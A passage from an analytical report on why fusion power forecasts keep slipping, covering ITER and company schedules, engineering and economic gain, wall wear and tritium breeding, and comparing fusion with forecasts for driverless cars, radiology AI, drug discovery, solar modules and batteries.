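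Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, in which the wait shortens by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. (One sentence in their text swaps the two slopes.) Neither trend is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17), and each line explains less than 8% of the variation. Extending the lines until the wait reaches zero puts the first plant in about 2105 and the first commercial plant in about 2100, which is the wrong order. The curve for the first plant fits better, explaining about a third of the variation, and reaches zero in about 2031. The same publications therefore give dates for a first plant more than 70 years apart, depending on whether the fit is a straight line or a curve.

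The recent pause in slippage seems real, because it is visible in the forecasts without fitting a curve. The two forecasts from 2012 put the first plant in 2042 and 2050, while nine of the eleven made between 2020 and 2022 put it between 2035 and 2042. The newer forecasts may not be better, since some come from companies that were using their dates to raise money.

### ITER's two schedules

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the official dates for its first plasma. Managers moved the date from 2016 to 2019 in 2011, to 2020 in 2012, and to 2025 in 2016. In 2024 they announced that operation would start in 2034. Between 2012 and 2024, the date slipped by 14 years, or about 1.2 years per year.

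That figure overstates the delay, because ITER's managers changed the event as well as the date. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the first plasma of 2025 would have been a brief test at less than 1% of full current, in an incomplete machine. The operation due in 2034 starts with a more complete machine and 27 months of research. Other milestones, whose definitions changed less, moved less between the two schedules.

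| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule | Slippage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First operation (redefined) | 2025 | 2034 | 1.1 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | About 0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 0.4 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 0.5 |

Official dates also change late. ITER's management had acknowledged since October 2020 that the 2025 date could not be met, but did not present a replacement until mid-2024. Until then, anyone who relied on the official schedule was using a date the project had already given up.

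If the deuterium-tritium date kept slipping by half a year each year, the 15-year wait of 2024 would become 30 years, and those experiments would begin in 2054. So far assembly is going better than that. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine main modules almost six months ahead of the new schedule. Workers lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027.

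### The companies' dates

Private companies promise electricity much sooner. Helion, based in Washington state, has the earliest date. In 2026 it changed the wording of its goals, and *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) compares the old statements with the new.

Helion originally expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Net electricity means generating more than the machine consumes, an engineering gain above 1. Helion's stated goal is now to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which requires only that some of the fusion energy becomes electricity. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but that's hard to accept because the term is common and its meaning is fairly plain.

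The second change concerns Orion, the power plant that Helion is building to supply Microsoft. In the summer of 2025, Helion still promised to begin supplying electricity in 2028. Its website now gives 2028 for "initial operations", a term it does not define. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in 2026 that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and an executive acknowledged that it would not do so before 2029 or 2030. Helion had always allowed for some ramp-up after the start, so the delay to full power may be small. But Siebens said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of 2028, and Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any electricity.

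A slippage rate does not capture this kind of change. The year is still 2028, so the rate is zero, even though the promised event may have changed from selling power to switching on a machine. Later the same month, TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still described Helion as planning to provide electricity to Microsoft by 2028. The change did not seem to deter investors. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round, bringing it to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

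Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, is building SPARC, an experimental tokamak meant to release more fusion energy than the heating it receives. Wurzel and Hsu give 2027 as the date for its record attempt. In August 2026, chief executive Bob Mumgaard said SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). *Less Than 10 Years?* (Tyler August, June 2026) reported that the company had also applied to connect a separate commercial plant to the grid in the 2030s. That range is so wide that the plant could be delayed by nine years without the company having to change its stated date.

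Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, thinks even this is too early, or at least its first half. In a Financial Times article excerpted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), he says that connecting a fusion power plant to the grid "will never happen" within the next five to 10 years. Taken literally, that rules out 2028 and any date before some point between 2031 and 2036, but not the end of Commonwealth's decade. Bécoulet works for a project whose deuterium-tritium experiments start in 2039, and the companies argue that smaller machines can progress faster than ITER. They have no working plant yet, and no fusion experiment has generated more electricity than its facility used.

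The newest official date, 2034, comes from a fusion strategy that the European Commission published on 2 December 2026. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) explains that the Commission wants rules, industry and finance in place by then so that companies can build the first commercial plants in the European Union. The date is not a target for generating electricity, and the Commission could meet it before any company had started to build.

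## What lies between a good Lawson score and a power plant?

The companies' dates are for power stations, which have to do much more than hold a hot, dense plasma. They have to run on their own electricity, make most of their own fuel, withstand the neutrons they produce, shed heat and restart quickly after repairs, all at a price customers will pay. The triple product measures none of these requirements, and engineers have almost no operating data on most of them.

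Several examples below use ARC, the 400-megawatt plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to build in Virginia after SPARC.

### Engineering gain

Engineering gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it consumes. For lasers it is far lower than scientific gain. NIF's record shot in April 2025 had a scientific gain of 4.1. However, a NIF shot draws about 300 to 400 MJ from the grid, based on the December 2022 figure, and less than 1% of that reaches the target as light. If a power station converted the record shot's 8.6 MJ of fusion energy into electricity at 40% efficiency, it would produce 3.4 MJ, an engineering gain of about 0.01.

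A laser plant's engineering gain is its scientific gain times the efficiency of the laser times the efficiency of turning heat into electricity. NIF's laser is about 0.6% efficient, so breaking even would take a scientific gain of about 400. Lasers with an efficiency of 10% would cut that to 25. Wurzel and Hsu think a plant would need a scientific gain of around 100, which with those lasers would give an engineering gain of 4. Getting from NIF's engineering gain of 0.01 to 4 therefore takes a scientific gain 24 times the record and lasers about 17 times as efficient as NIF's. Records for scientific gain don't measure progress on laser efficiency.

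Magnetic machines lose less energy in heating the plasma. If the heating equipment delivers half of its electricity to the plasma, and the plant again converts 40% of the fusion energy to electricity, engineering gain is a fifth of scientific gain. That gives 0.13 for JET's record, 2 for ITER's target of 10, and 4 for a gain of 20. At a gain of 20, heating the plasma uses a quarter of the plant's electricity, and coolant pumps and magnet refrigeration use some of the rest. Raising the gain further brings diminishing returns. Doubling it from 20 to 40 frees electricity equal to 5% of the fusion power, and doubling it again frees only 2.5%.

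Commonwealth Fusion's ARC reactor exists only as a design. Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor* summarises the five peer-reviewed papers in which the company describes a tokamak with high-temperature superconducting magnets, 15-minute pulses, and molten salt to carry the heat away. Gibney (2026) reports in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* that the company thinks the papers "confirm" that ARC will produce more electricity than it consumes if built as intended. Some other researchers want results from a working reactor first and think big engineering challenges remain.

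### Tritium

Seawater contains plenty of deuterium, but tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so hardly any occurs naturally. The ARC plant is designed to produce 1,130 megawatts of fusion power. At 17.6 MeV per reaction, it would burn about 63 kilograms of tritium in a year at full power.

The plant has to make its own tritium. A blanket, typically about a metre thick, surrounds the plasma, catches the neutrons, turns their energy into heat, and shields the magnets. It also contains lithium, and a neutron that hits a lithium nucleus can split it into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so without extra neutrons, every one would have to produce a tritium nucleus to replace the fuel burned. Steel absorbs some neutrons and others escape through openings, so designers add a material such as lead or beryllium that can emit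 two neutrons when one strikes it. If ARC's blanket replaced only 95% of the tritium burned, the operator would have to buy about 3 kilograms a year.

Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026) write in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* that no one has ever deployed a blanket of this kind. In calculating a plant's finances, they treat deuterium and lithium as free, which is reasonable because the plant uses so little of either. They also assume that the blanket breeds enough tritium.

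### Walls that wear out

Neutrons carry 80% of the energy released by deuterium-tritium fusion, and they damage whatever stops them. Knocking an atom out of place in a solid takes roughly 40 to 80 electronvolts, and each neutron arrives with 14.1 million. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the number of times neutrons have knocked the average atom out of position. Nuclear reactions in the wall also create helium, which doesn't dissolve in metal and builds up inside it.

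Whyte and colleagues turn this into a limit on the fusion energy that can pass through each square metre of wall before the operator has to replace it. They assume the wall survives 25 displacements per atom and estimate that a megawatt of neutrons through each square metre for a year causes about ten. Since neutrons carry 80% of the fusion power, the limit is 25 / (0.8 × 10), or about 3.1 megawatt-years per square metre. ARC's design puts 4 megawatts through each square metre, so its wall would last a little over nine months of operation.

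The authors acknowledge that little or no direct data supports any such limit, and they try values from 0.1 to 6. Data is scarce because reaching the limit takes a great deal of fusion. JET's record shot of 2023 sent 69 MJ of fusion energy through a surface of about 100 square metres, and it would take around 140 million such shots to get there. ITER, at its planned power density of 0.7 megawatts per square metre, would need four and a half years of uninterrupted fusion at full power. Europe's IFMIF-DONES, a materials-testing facility included in Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), is one attempt to get the data without a reactor.

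Removing heat is a separate problem. The helium nuclei stay in the plasma and warm it, so their fifth of the fusion power, plus any outside heating, has to leave through the plasma's edge. In ARC that is at least 226 megawatts. Spread evenly over the design's 285 square metres, it would be a manageable 0.8 megawatts per square metre. But a tokamak's magnetic field steers much of the heat onto narrow strips of an armoured component, the divertor. If all of it landed on strips covering a twentieth of the surface, they would receive 16 megawatts per square metre. Designers try to make the edge of the plasma radiate the heat away before it reaches the divertor. Whyte and colleagues take 10 megawatts per square metre of total fusion power, averaged over the wall, as the likely limit of cooling technology. JET reached 0.16 in its best shot for scientific gain.

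ARC's short pulses could also make its wall fail. With 15-minute pulses, the wall would heat and cool about 27,000 times in nine months, and the repeated thermal stress can crack components well before neutrons ruin them.

### Time spent on replacement

A plant earns nothing while workers replace the wall. Whyte and colleagues define utilisation, *U*, as the fraction of the calendar that the plant spends producing fusion power:

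*U* = 1 / (1 + replacement time × power density / fluence limit)

The fluence limit is the energy each square metre of wall can take before replacement. Suppose it is 10 megawatt-years per square metre, about three times the paper's estimate of 3.1, and that a replacement takes half a year. At 4 megawatts per square metre, the wall lasts two and a half years and *U* is 0.83. At 8 megawatts per square metre, the wall lasts half as long and *U* falls to 0.71. Average output rises from 3.3 to 5.7 megawatts per square metre, so doubling the power density multiplies revenue by only 1.7. With a limit of 3.1, the same doubling would multiply revenue by 1.4.

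Extrapolating from plasma performance can overstate a plant's average output. Better plasmas allow a higher power density, but the reactor wall then reaches its fluence limit sooner, so the plant loses more of the benefit to downtime for replacement. However high the power density, average output per unit of wall area cannot exceed the fluence limit divided by the replacement time.

ITER's engineers expect to need two years to change the 740 modules of its blanket by remote control. With a limit of 3.1, a power plant that took that long could average at most about 1.6 megawatts per square metre. Under the paper's standard assumptions, it needs about 1.8 to cover its costs, so it would lose money however good its plasma was.

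Whyte and colleagues conclude that a plant should finish the job in three months or less, and their standard case assumes about five weeks, the time a conventional nuclear plant takes to refuel. Proposed ways to work that fast, none yet tried in a power plant, include a vacuum vessel that splits in half, magnets that workers can take apart, and walls of flowing liquid that never need replacing.

### Economic gain

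Economic gain is a plant's lifetime income divided by its lifetime costs. Whyte and colleagues modelled it on Lawson's criterion, which compares heating and losses in a cubic metre of plasma, regardless of the machine's design. Economic gain instead compares income and costs for a square metre of the surface around the plasma, because all the fusion energy passes through that surface in any design. The income comes from selling energy. The costs are replacing the wall, any fuel capsules the plant uses up, and a fixed annual payment for building, financing and staffing the plant. Economic gain has to be at least 1, and preferably 1.5 or more.

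In their standard case, a plant running at 4 megawatts per square metre with a utilisation of 0.89 sells 40% of its fusion energy as electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, earning $1.24 million per square metre a year. Replacing the wall costs $300,000 per square metre about every ten and a half months, or $340,000 a year. Building the plant costs $10 million per square metre, which at a real interest rate of 2% over 30 years comes to $450,000 a year. The economic gain is 1.24 / (0.34 + 0.45), or about 1.6.

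The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. All the gains follow from the paper's formulas.

| Change to the standard case | Economic gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.58 |
| Wall replacement takes 6 months instead of 5 weeks | 1.26 |
| Real interest rate is 5% instead of 2% | 1.25 |
| Plant costs $15 million per square metre instead of $10 million | 1.23 |
| Power density is 2 megawatts per square metre instead of 4 | 1.05 |
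| Electricity sells for $60 per megawatt-hour instead of $100 | 0.95 |
| Wall replacement takes 2 years, as at ITER | 0.71 |
| 5% interest and $15 million per square metre | 0.94 |

SPARC costs roughly $15 million per square metre, and ITER about three times that. Both are first-of-a-kind experiments, so later plants should be cheaper. But the plant in the last row, which costs as much as SPARC and is financed at 5% interest, loses money even though it works perfectly.

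Of the model's ten inputs, only power density depends directly on how well the plasma performs. The paper's scans put the threshold at about 2 megawatts per square metre, and no commercial design it surveyed falls below that. Those designs are not a fully independent check, because the model's construction cost comes partly from them. The paper also concludes that a wall that is cheap and quick to replace is far better than one that lasts as long as possible. In its equations, though, the wall's life appears only as a divisor of the replacement time and the replacement cost, so doubling the life is exactly as good as halving both. The paper's advice therefore depends on which is easier to achieve, and no one knows that yet.

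The limits on cost are severe. If a plant had to replace a solid metre of steel behind each square metre of wall, the finished part would have to cost no more than about $38,000 a tonne. Cars cost about $25,000 a tonne after a century of mass production, while a nuclear submarine costs around $350,000 a tonne and a large jet engine nearly $4 million. Designs such as ARC therefore fill most of the blanket with liquid, which operators can reuse, and keep the solid part to a few per cent.

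Laser plants have a similar problem with their fuel capsules. Even if the building and the walls cost nothing, the capsules would have to cost less than 1.1 cents per megajoule of fusion energy, and the paper's more realistic goal is about 0.2 cents. At that price, a capsule that released 100 times the 2 MJ of laser light NIF uses could cost 40 cents. A plant with 2,200 megawatts of fusion power would use 11 of these capsules every second, or about 350 million a year at full power. NIF's record shot, by contrast, succeeded partly because its target was unusually well made.

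Economic gain resembles Lawson's criterion in form, but its threshold is much less fixed. It depends on changing electricity prices and interest rates and on guesses about what a plant will cost, whereas how readily deuterium and tritium fuse at a given temperature does not change. The authors call a gain of 1 necessary but insufficient, since the model leaves out taxes and the costs of development, regulation and dismantling the plant. Their historical costs are also unreliable, because experimenters rarely published proper accounts and most of the figures came from news articles and websites such as Wikipedia.

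The authors also have a stake in the answer. All of them are affiliated with Rutherford Energy Ventures, a consultancy and investment adviser for fusion. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026), Whyte and Lo co-founded it, and Whyte also co-founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose ARC is among the designs in the paper. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority appointed Whyte chief executive in August 2026, according to Physics World's *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability*. These ties don't make the algebra wrong, and the paper shows openly how easily a plant can fail, but its standard case is generous, particularly in its 2% interest rate.

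Bohnlein, Bose and colleagues (2026) give a less favourable estimate in *Too cheap to meter?*. They put the average cost of electricity from mature fusion plants at about $110 to $144 per megawatt-hour, depending on the type of design. At a price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the economic gain would be roughly 0.7 to 0.9, although the two groups do not count exactly the same costs.

### How fast would the cost fall?

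These figures are for mature plants. The first ones will cost more, and how quickly later ones get cheaper depends on fusion's experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time production doubles. Earlier studies usually assumed 8 to 20%. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich argued in *Nature Energy* in 2026 that 2 to 8% is more sensible. Tang told IET that this was the first range for fusion power plants based on evidence.

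No commercial fusion plant exists, so researchers have to infer how quickly fusion's costs would fall from technologies that share its features. Large, complicated plants adapted to each site tend to get cheaper slowly, because companies build few of them and each differs from the last. Small, identical, factory-made products tend to get cheaper quickly. Current fusion plant designs look much more like the large, site-specific plants.

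The number of doublings needed to halve the cost is log(0.5) / log(1 − experience rate).

| Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Plants needed, starting from one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (bottom of Tang's range) | 34 | About 20 billion |
| 8% (top of Tang's range, bottom of the usual one) | 8 | About 320 |
| 20% (top of the usual range) | 3 | 9 |
| 23% (solar panels) | Under 3 | 6 |

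If each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost by 2%, experience will never halve it. At 8% it might, after about 320 plants. Under the most optimistic earlier assumption, it would take only nine. Halving the cost matters because Whyte and colleagues' figures imply that ARC would cost about $8,500 per kilowatt, while a study on the MIT Climate Portal finds that fusion could supply up to 30% of Europe's electricity by 2100 if it costs less than $4,000 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $5,000 today.

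People in the industry still expect learning by doing to lower costs. Lo told MIT News that it happens in all "deep technology" sectors, citing the sequencing of a human genome, which is a million times cheaper than it was 25 years ago. Lo expects fusion to follow the pattern, "but maybe not to the same degree". The genome example is weak evidence for fusion, because laboratories have sequenced far more genomes than anyone will build power plants.

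A better reply is that the cost of some parts may fall faster than the cost of the whole plant. In the standard case, one plant wears out about 34 walls in 30 years, so ten plants would use about 340. That is more than eight doublings in the number of walls, compared with just over three in the number of plants. If the cost of a wall fell 8% with each doubling, it would halve. Walls make up over 40% of the annual cost in the standard case. This only works if the plants share a design, and companies are currently pursuing very different ones.

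Slow learning would not necessarily delay the first plant either, because that plant can sell power at a loss or to a customer who will pay extra. In an industry survey that Physics World cites, 71% of 65 companies expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Tang's result mainly affects profitable deployment and wide adoption, which most forecasts of a first plant leave out.

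### Did the dates slip because the money ran short?

Some fusion researchers think the main obstacle was a lack of money. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's Fusion Research Center, argues that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. On this account, funding roughly followed the price of oil, surging after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when prices fell in the late 1980s. The programme then stagnated for twenty years because no one was investing enough to solve all the necessary problems.

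The 1976 US plan is the best evidence for this view, because it linked fusion's schedule to funding before the cuts. Actual funding came closest to the plan's level-budget case, in which fusion power might never arrive. The forecast dates also fit this view. Rose's 1968 forecast centred on 1998, and in 1976, after funding had begun to arrive, ERDA's planners still gave 1998 under their reference budget. The budget then fell by more than half, and by 1990 planners had moved the demonstration plant back by more than two decades.

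But those dates are promises, and planners who want a large budget have a strong incentive to attach an early date to it, as companies do when they raise capital. No one funded the faster versions of the 1976 plan, so no one knows whether they would have worked. When ERDA's planners wrote the plan, the record triple product was still about 2,000 times too low for ignition. They were estimating the cost of solving problems, such as building a working blanket, that no one had seriously attempted.

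Funding and engineering are also hard to separate because governments spent most of their fusion money on plasma research. CSIS's *Powering U.S. Innovation* estimates that only 1.2% of the US government's fusion budget went toward commercialisation between 2020 and 2023. The blankets and walls might be missing because they are very hard to build, or because hardly anyone paid for the work. If the second is true, Paz-Soldan is right about the cause, but the work still has to be done, and money cannot speed all of it up. Extra money can build a second test facility, but each wall sample still has to absorb years' worth of neutrons.

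ITER's history suggests that large sums are not enough. ERDA's 1976 plan called for $15 billion, roughly $74 billion in today's money, for the whole route to a demonstration reactor. Estimates of ITER's cost run from $25 billion to $60 billion, so this one experiment may have cost most of that amount, and its dates still slipped. ITER is an awkward test, though, because some of the delay may come from having each partner build its own share of the components and not from the engineering.

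The recent surge in funding is a better test. Private investors put in $10.6 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nuclear fusion* (2026). Physics World reports almost $4.5 billion for the latest year, up 70% on the year before. CSIS estimates that China mobilised at least $6.5 billion of public money between 2023 and 2025, almost three times the US government's fusion research budget. Together, these sums are still well under half of the 1976 total, and the companies want more. In September 2025, Commonwealth's chief executive asked Congress for a one-time $10 billion (Zhang, 2025).

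If lack of money was the bottleneck, well-funded programmes should now reach engineering milestones close to the dates they set when the money arrived, and China's higher spending should put it ahead. The milestones are a blanket that breeds more tritium than the plasma burns, a wall material that survives 25 displacements per atom, and a wall replacement that takes weeks. If the engineering was the bottleneck, dates will keep slipping after the money arrives, and different programmes will get stuck at the same steps for technical reasons, such as a wall sample that cracks too early.

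Either way, the test needs milestones with fixed definitions, and Helion's recent revisions show that definitions can change. The test will also take time, because SPARC, the next big experiment, will not extract energy for sale. Even if SPARC breaks the triple-product record in 2027, all three milestones will still be unmet.

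## In which other technologies did a metric predict deployment, and in which did it not?

Driverless cars, medical image reading and drug discovery, like fusion, had metrics that improved quickly while deployment fell far behind the forecasts, so fusion's record may not be due only to its unusual difficulty. Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries kept up with their trends or beat them. The difference seems to be that the solar and battery trends were prices of products people were already buying.

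### Driverless cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver or the car ends autonomous driving. The usual metric was miles driven per intervention. Google's project, now Waymo, averaged about 1,200 miles in its first report, which covered driving through November 2015, and about 5,100 a year later.

American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles. A forecaster in late 2016 who used that as the threshold would have found the metric 6.6 doublings short of it. The metric had just doubled twice in a year, and at that rate it would have reached the threshold in early 2020, about when the industry was promising driverless cars. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later.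 In April 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020.

In 2020 Waymo averaged about 30,000 miles between interventions, a seventeenth of the threshold, based on only 21 interventions. The average fell to about 8,000 in 2021. But in October 2020 Waymo began selling driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix that it had mapped in detail. The predicted date of 2020 was therefore right for first deployment, even though the metric was far below the threshold, but it was badly wrong for a million cars.

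An intervention rate measures how often a supervised car needs help. A driverless car has to reach a safe stop by itself, and its owner has to hire remote staff to assist it, win over regulators and buy a fleet. Meeting these requirements has taken most of the time since 2020. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives a count of 13 metropolitan areas at the time and reproduces Bloomberg's fleet estimates for each, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and about 100 each in Dallas and Nashville.

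By October, Waymo's service covered 15 areas with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would still be only a fiftieth of the fleet that Musk expected in 2020.

Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to regulators' data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is around 24 rides a day for each of its roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, earning Waymo nothing, and the number of miles between interventions has no bearing on the cost of those empty miles.

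### Medical image reading

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" (Jones 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job than radiologists within five years, or 10 at most, which put the deadline between 2021 and 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

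On one reading, the metric reached its threshold within a year. In *CheXNet* (2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues compared an AI model with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. A perfect reader scores 1. They had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia, so they scored the model and each radiologist against the other four readers. The model averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387.

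That lead was probably not statistically significant. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) reanalysed the result and pointed out that the test set contained only about 60 cases of pneumonia. The original analysis also did not account for how much the result depended on which four radiologists took part.

Companies have since released many more accurate products. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way.

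The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and their average salary rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. According to AuntMinnie (2026), hospitals offered 1,239 training posts in diagnostic radiology this year, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them. Applicants may be getting more cautious, though, since Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a smaller pool. Jones also cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast because technologists take the images and don't read them.

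Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains why high test scores have not led to AI doing radiologists' jobs. Tests overstate the models' performance, which can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Of the models approved in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Most models also look for a single finding in a single type of scan. About 60% of models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up a minority of American imaging.

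Breast screening had already shown that a good test score does not guarantee a medical benefit. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists who used software to flag suspicious areas on mammograms did better than radiologists without it. The FDA approved the software in 1998, Medicare (the public insurer for older Americans) began paying $7 extra per scan in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while specialists who read the same films without them found 68%. Many apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The extra payment had more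 to do with the software's wide adoption than its accuracy did.

AI must also meet legal and insurance requirements. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own. Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job, taking up 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. If AI took over all of that, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64), assuming the remaining work grows in step with the number of scans. Radiologists might still be fully occupied if demand for scans also rose. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s and reading became faster, imaging per insured American rose 60% in eight years. AI could replace more of the work of the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little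 except read scans.

Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had been about image analysis only. On that claim Hinton was partly right, since software now matches specialists at some tasks. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace many radiologists now, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. Better evidence may soon come from Europe. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review. If Katz is right, regulation was the bottleneck, and no accuracy score could have predicted when the rules would change.

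### Drug discovery

Drug companies start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. Cheaper DNA sequencing was supposed to supply better targets. Of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, sequencing fell in cost the fastest, by an average of about 57% a year, or more than 20,000-fold over the 13 years covered. Screening, which tests large collections of molecules against a target, also became much cheaper.

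In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public project to sequence the human genome, and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected companies to be selling gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. Genetics did lead to some drugs, such as the cholesterol-lowering antibodies that American regulators approved in 2015. But while sequencing got cheaper, drug research as a whole became less productive. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but productivity has not returned to anywhere near its old level.

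Cheap DNA sequencing can suggest a drug target, but companies also need to know whether acting on that target would help patients. They find out mainly through clinical trials, which take years and which most candidate drugs fail.

The sequencing trend was a good forecast of the price of sequencing, which laboratories were already buying, and failed only when people used it to forecast a different product.

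### Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of about 2,330-fold after inflation. From 1980, solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond compare solar with coal, whose price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and with American nuclear power, which generally became two to three times as expensive.

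Extending that trend gives a price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030. The formulas in Farmer and Lafond's model imply a 95% range of roughly 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond calculated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. So even a successful method leaves an uncertainty of more than sevenfold in each direction after 17 years.

The same formulas give about 27 cents a watt for 2024. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules that year for around 10 cents a watt, or 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That price is within the model's 95% range but near the bottom, so the forecast was too high. Most energy-system models erred further in the same direction. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), these models have historically overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how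 fast people would deploy it.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used solar module prices up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. It forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. The investment bank Lazard put the actual cost in the United States at about 15 to 23 cents. Households also pay for installation, wiring and sales, and those costs did not fall as quickly as module prices.

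Lithium-ion batteries had a shorter cost record when forecasters began to extrapolate it. In 2015 Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson collected published estimates of the cost of battery packs for electric cars. The industry average had fallen about 14% a year since 2007, to around $410 per kilowatt-hour in 2014. The leading manufacturers' costs were already about $300 and falling 8% a year. Extended to 2024 and adjusted for inflation, the industry trend gives about $120 and the leading manufacturers' trend about $170. BloombergNEF's survey for 2024 found an average of $115, across a slightly different mix of batteries. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide that year.

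### Tests on many technologies at once

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. Among the formulas were Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. For each technology, they fitted the formulas to data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they dropped it.

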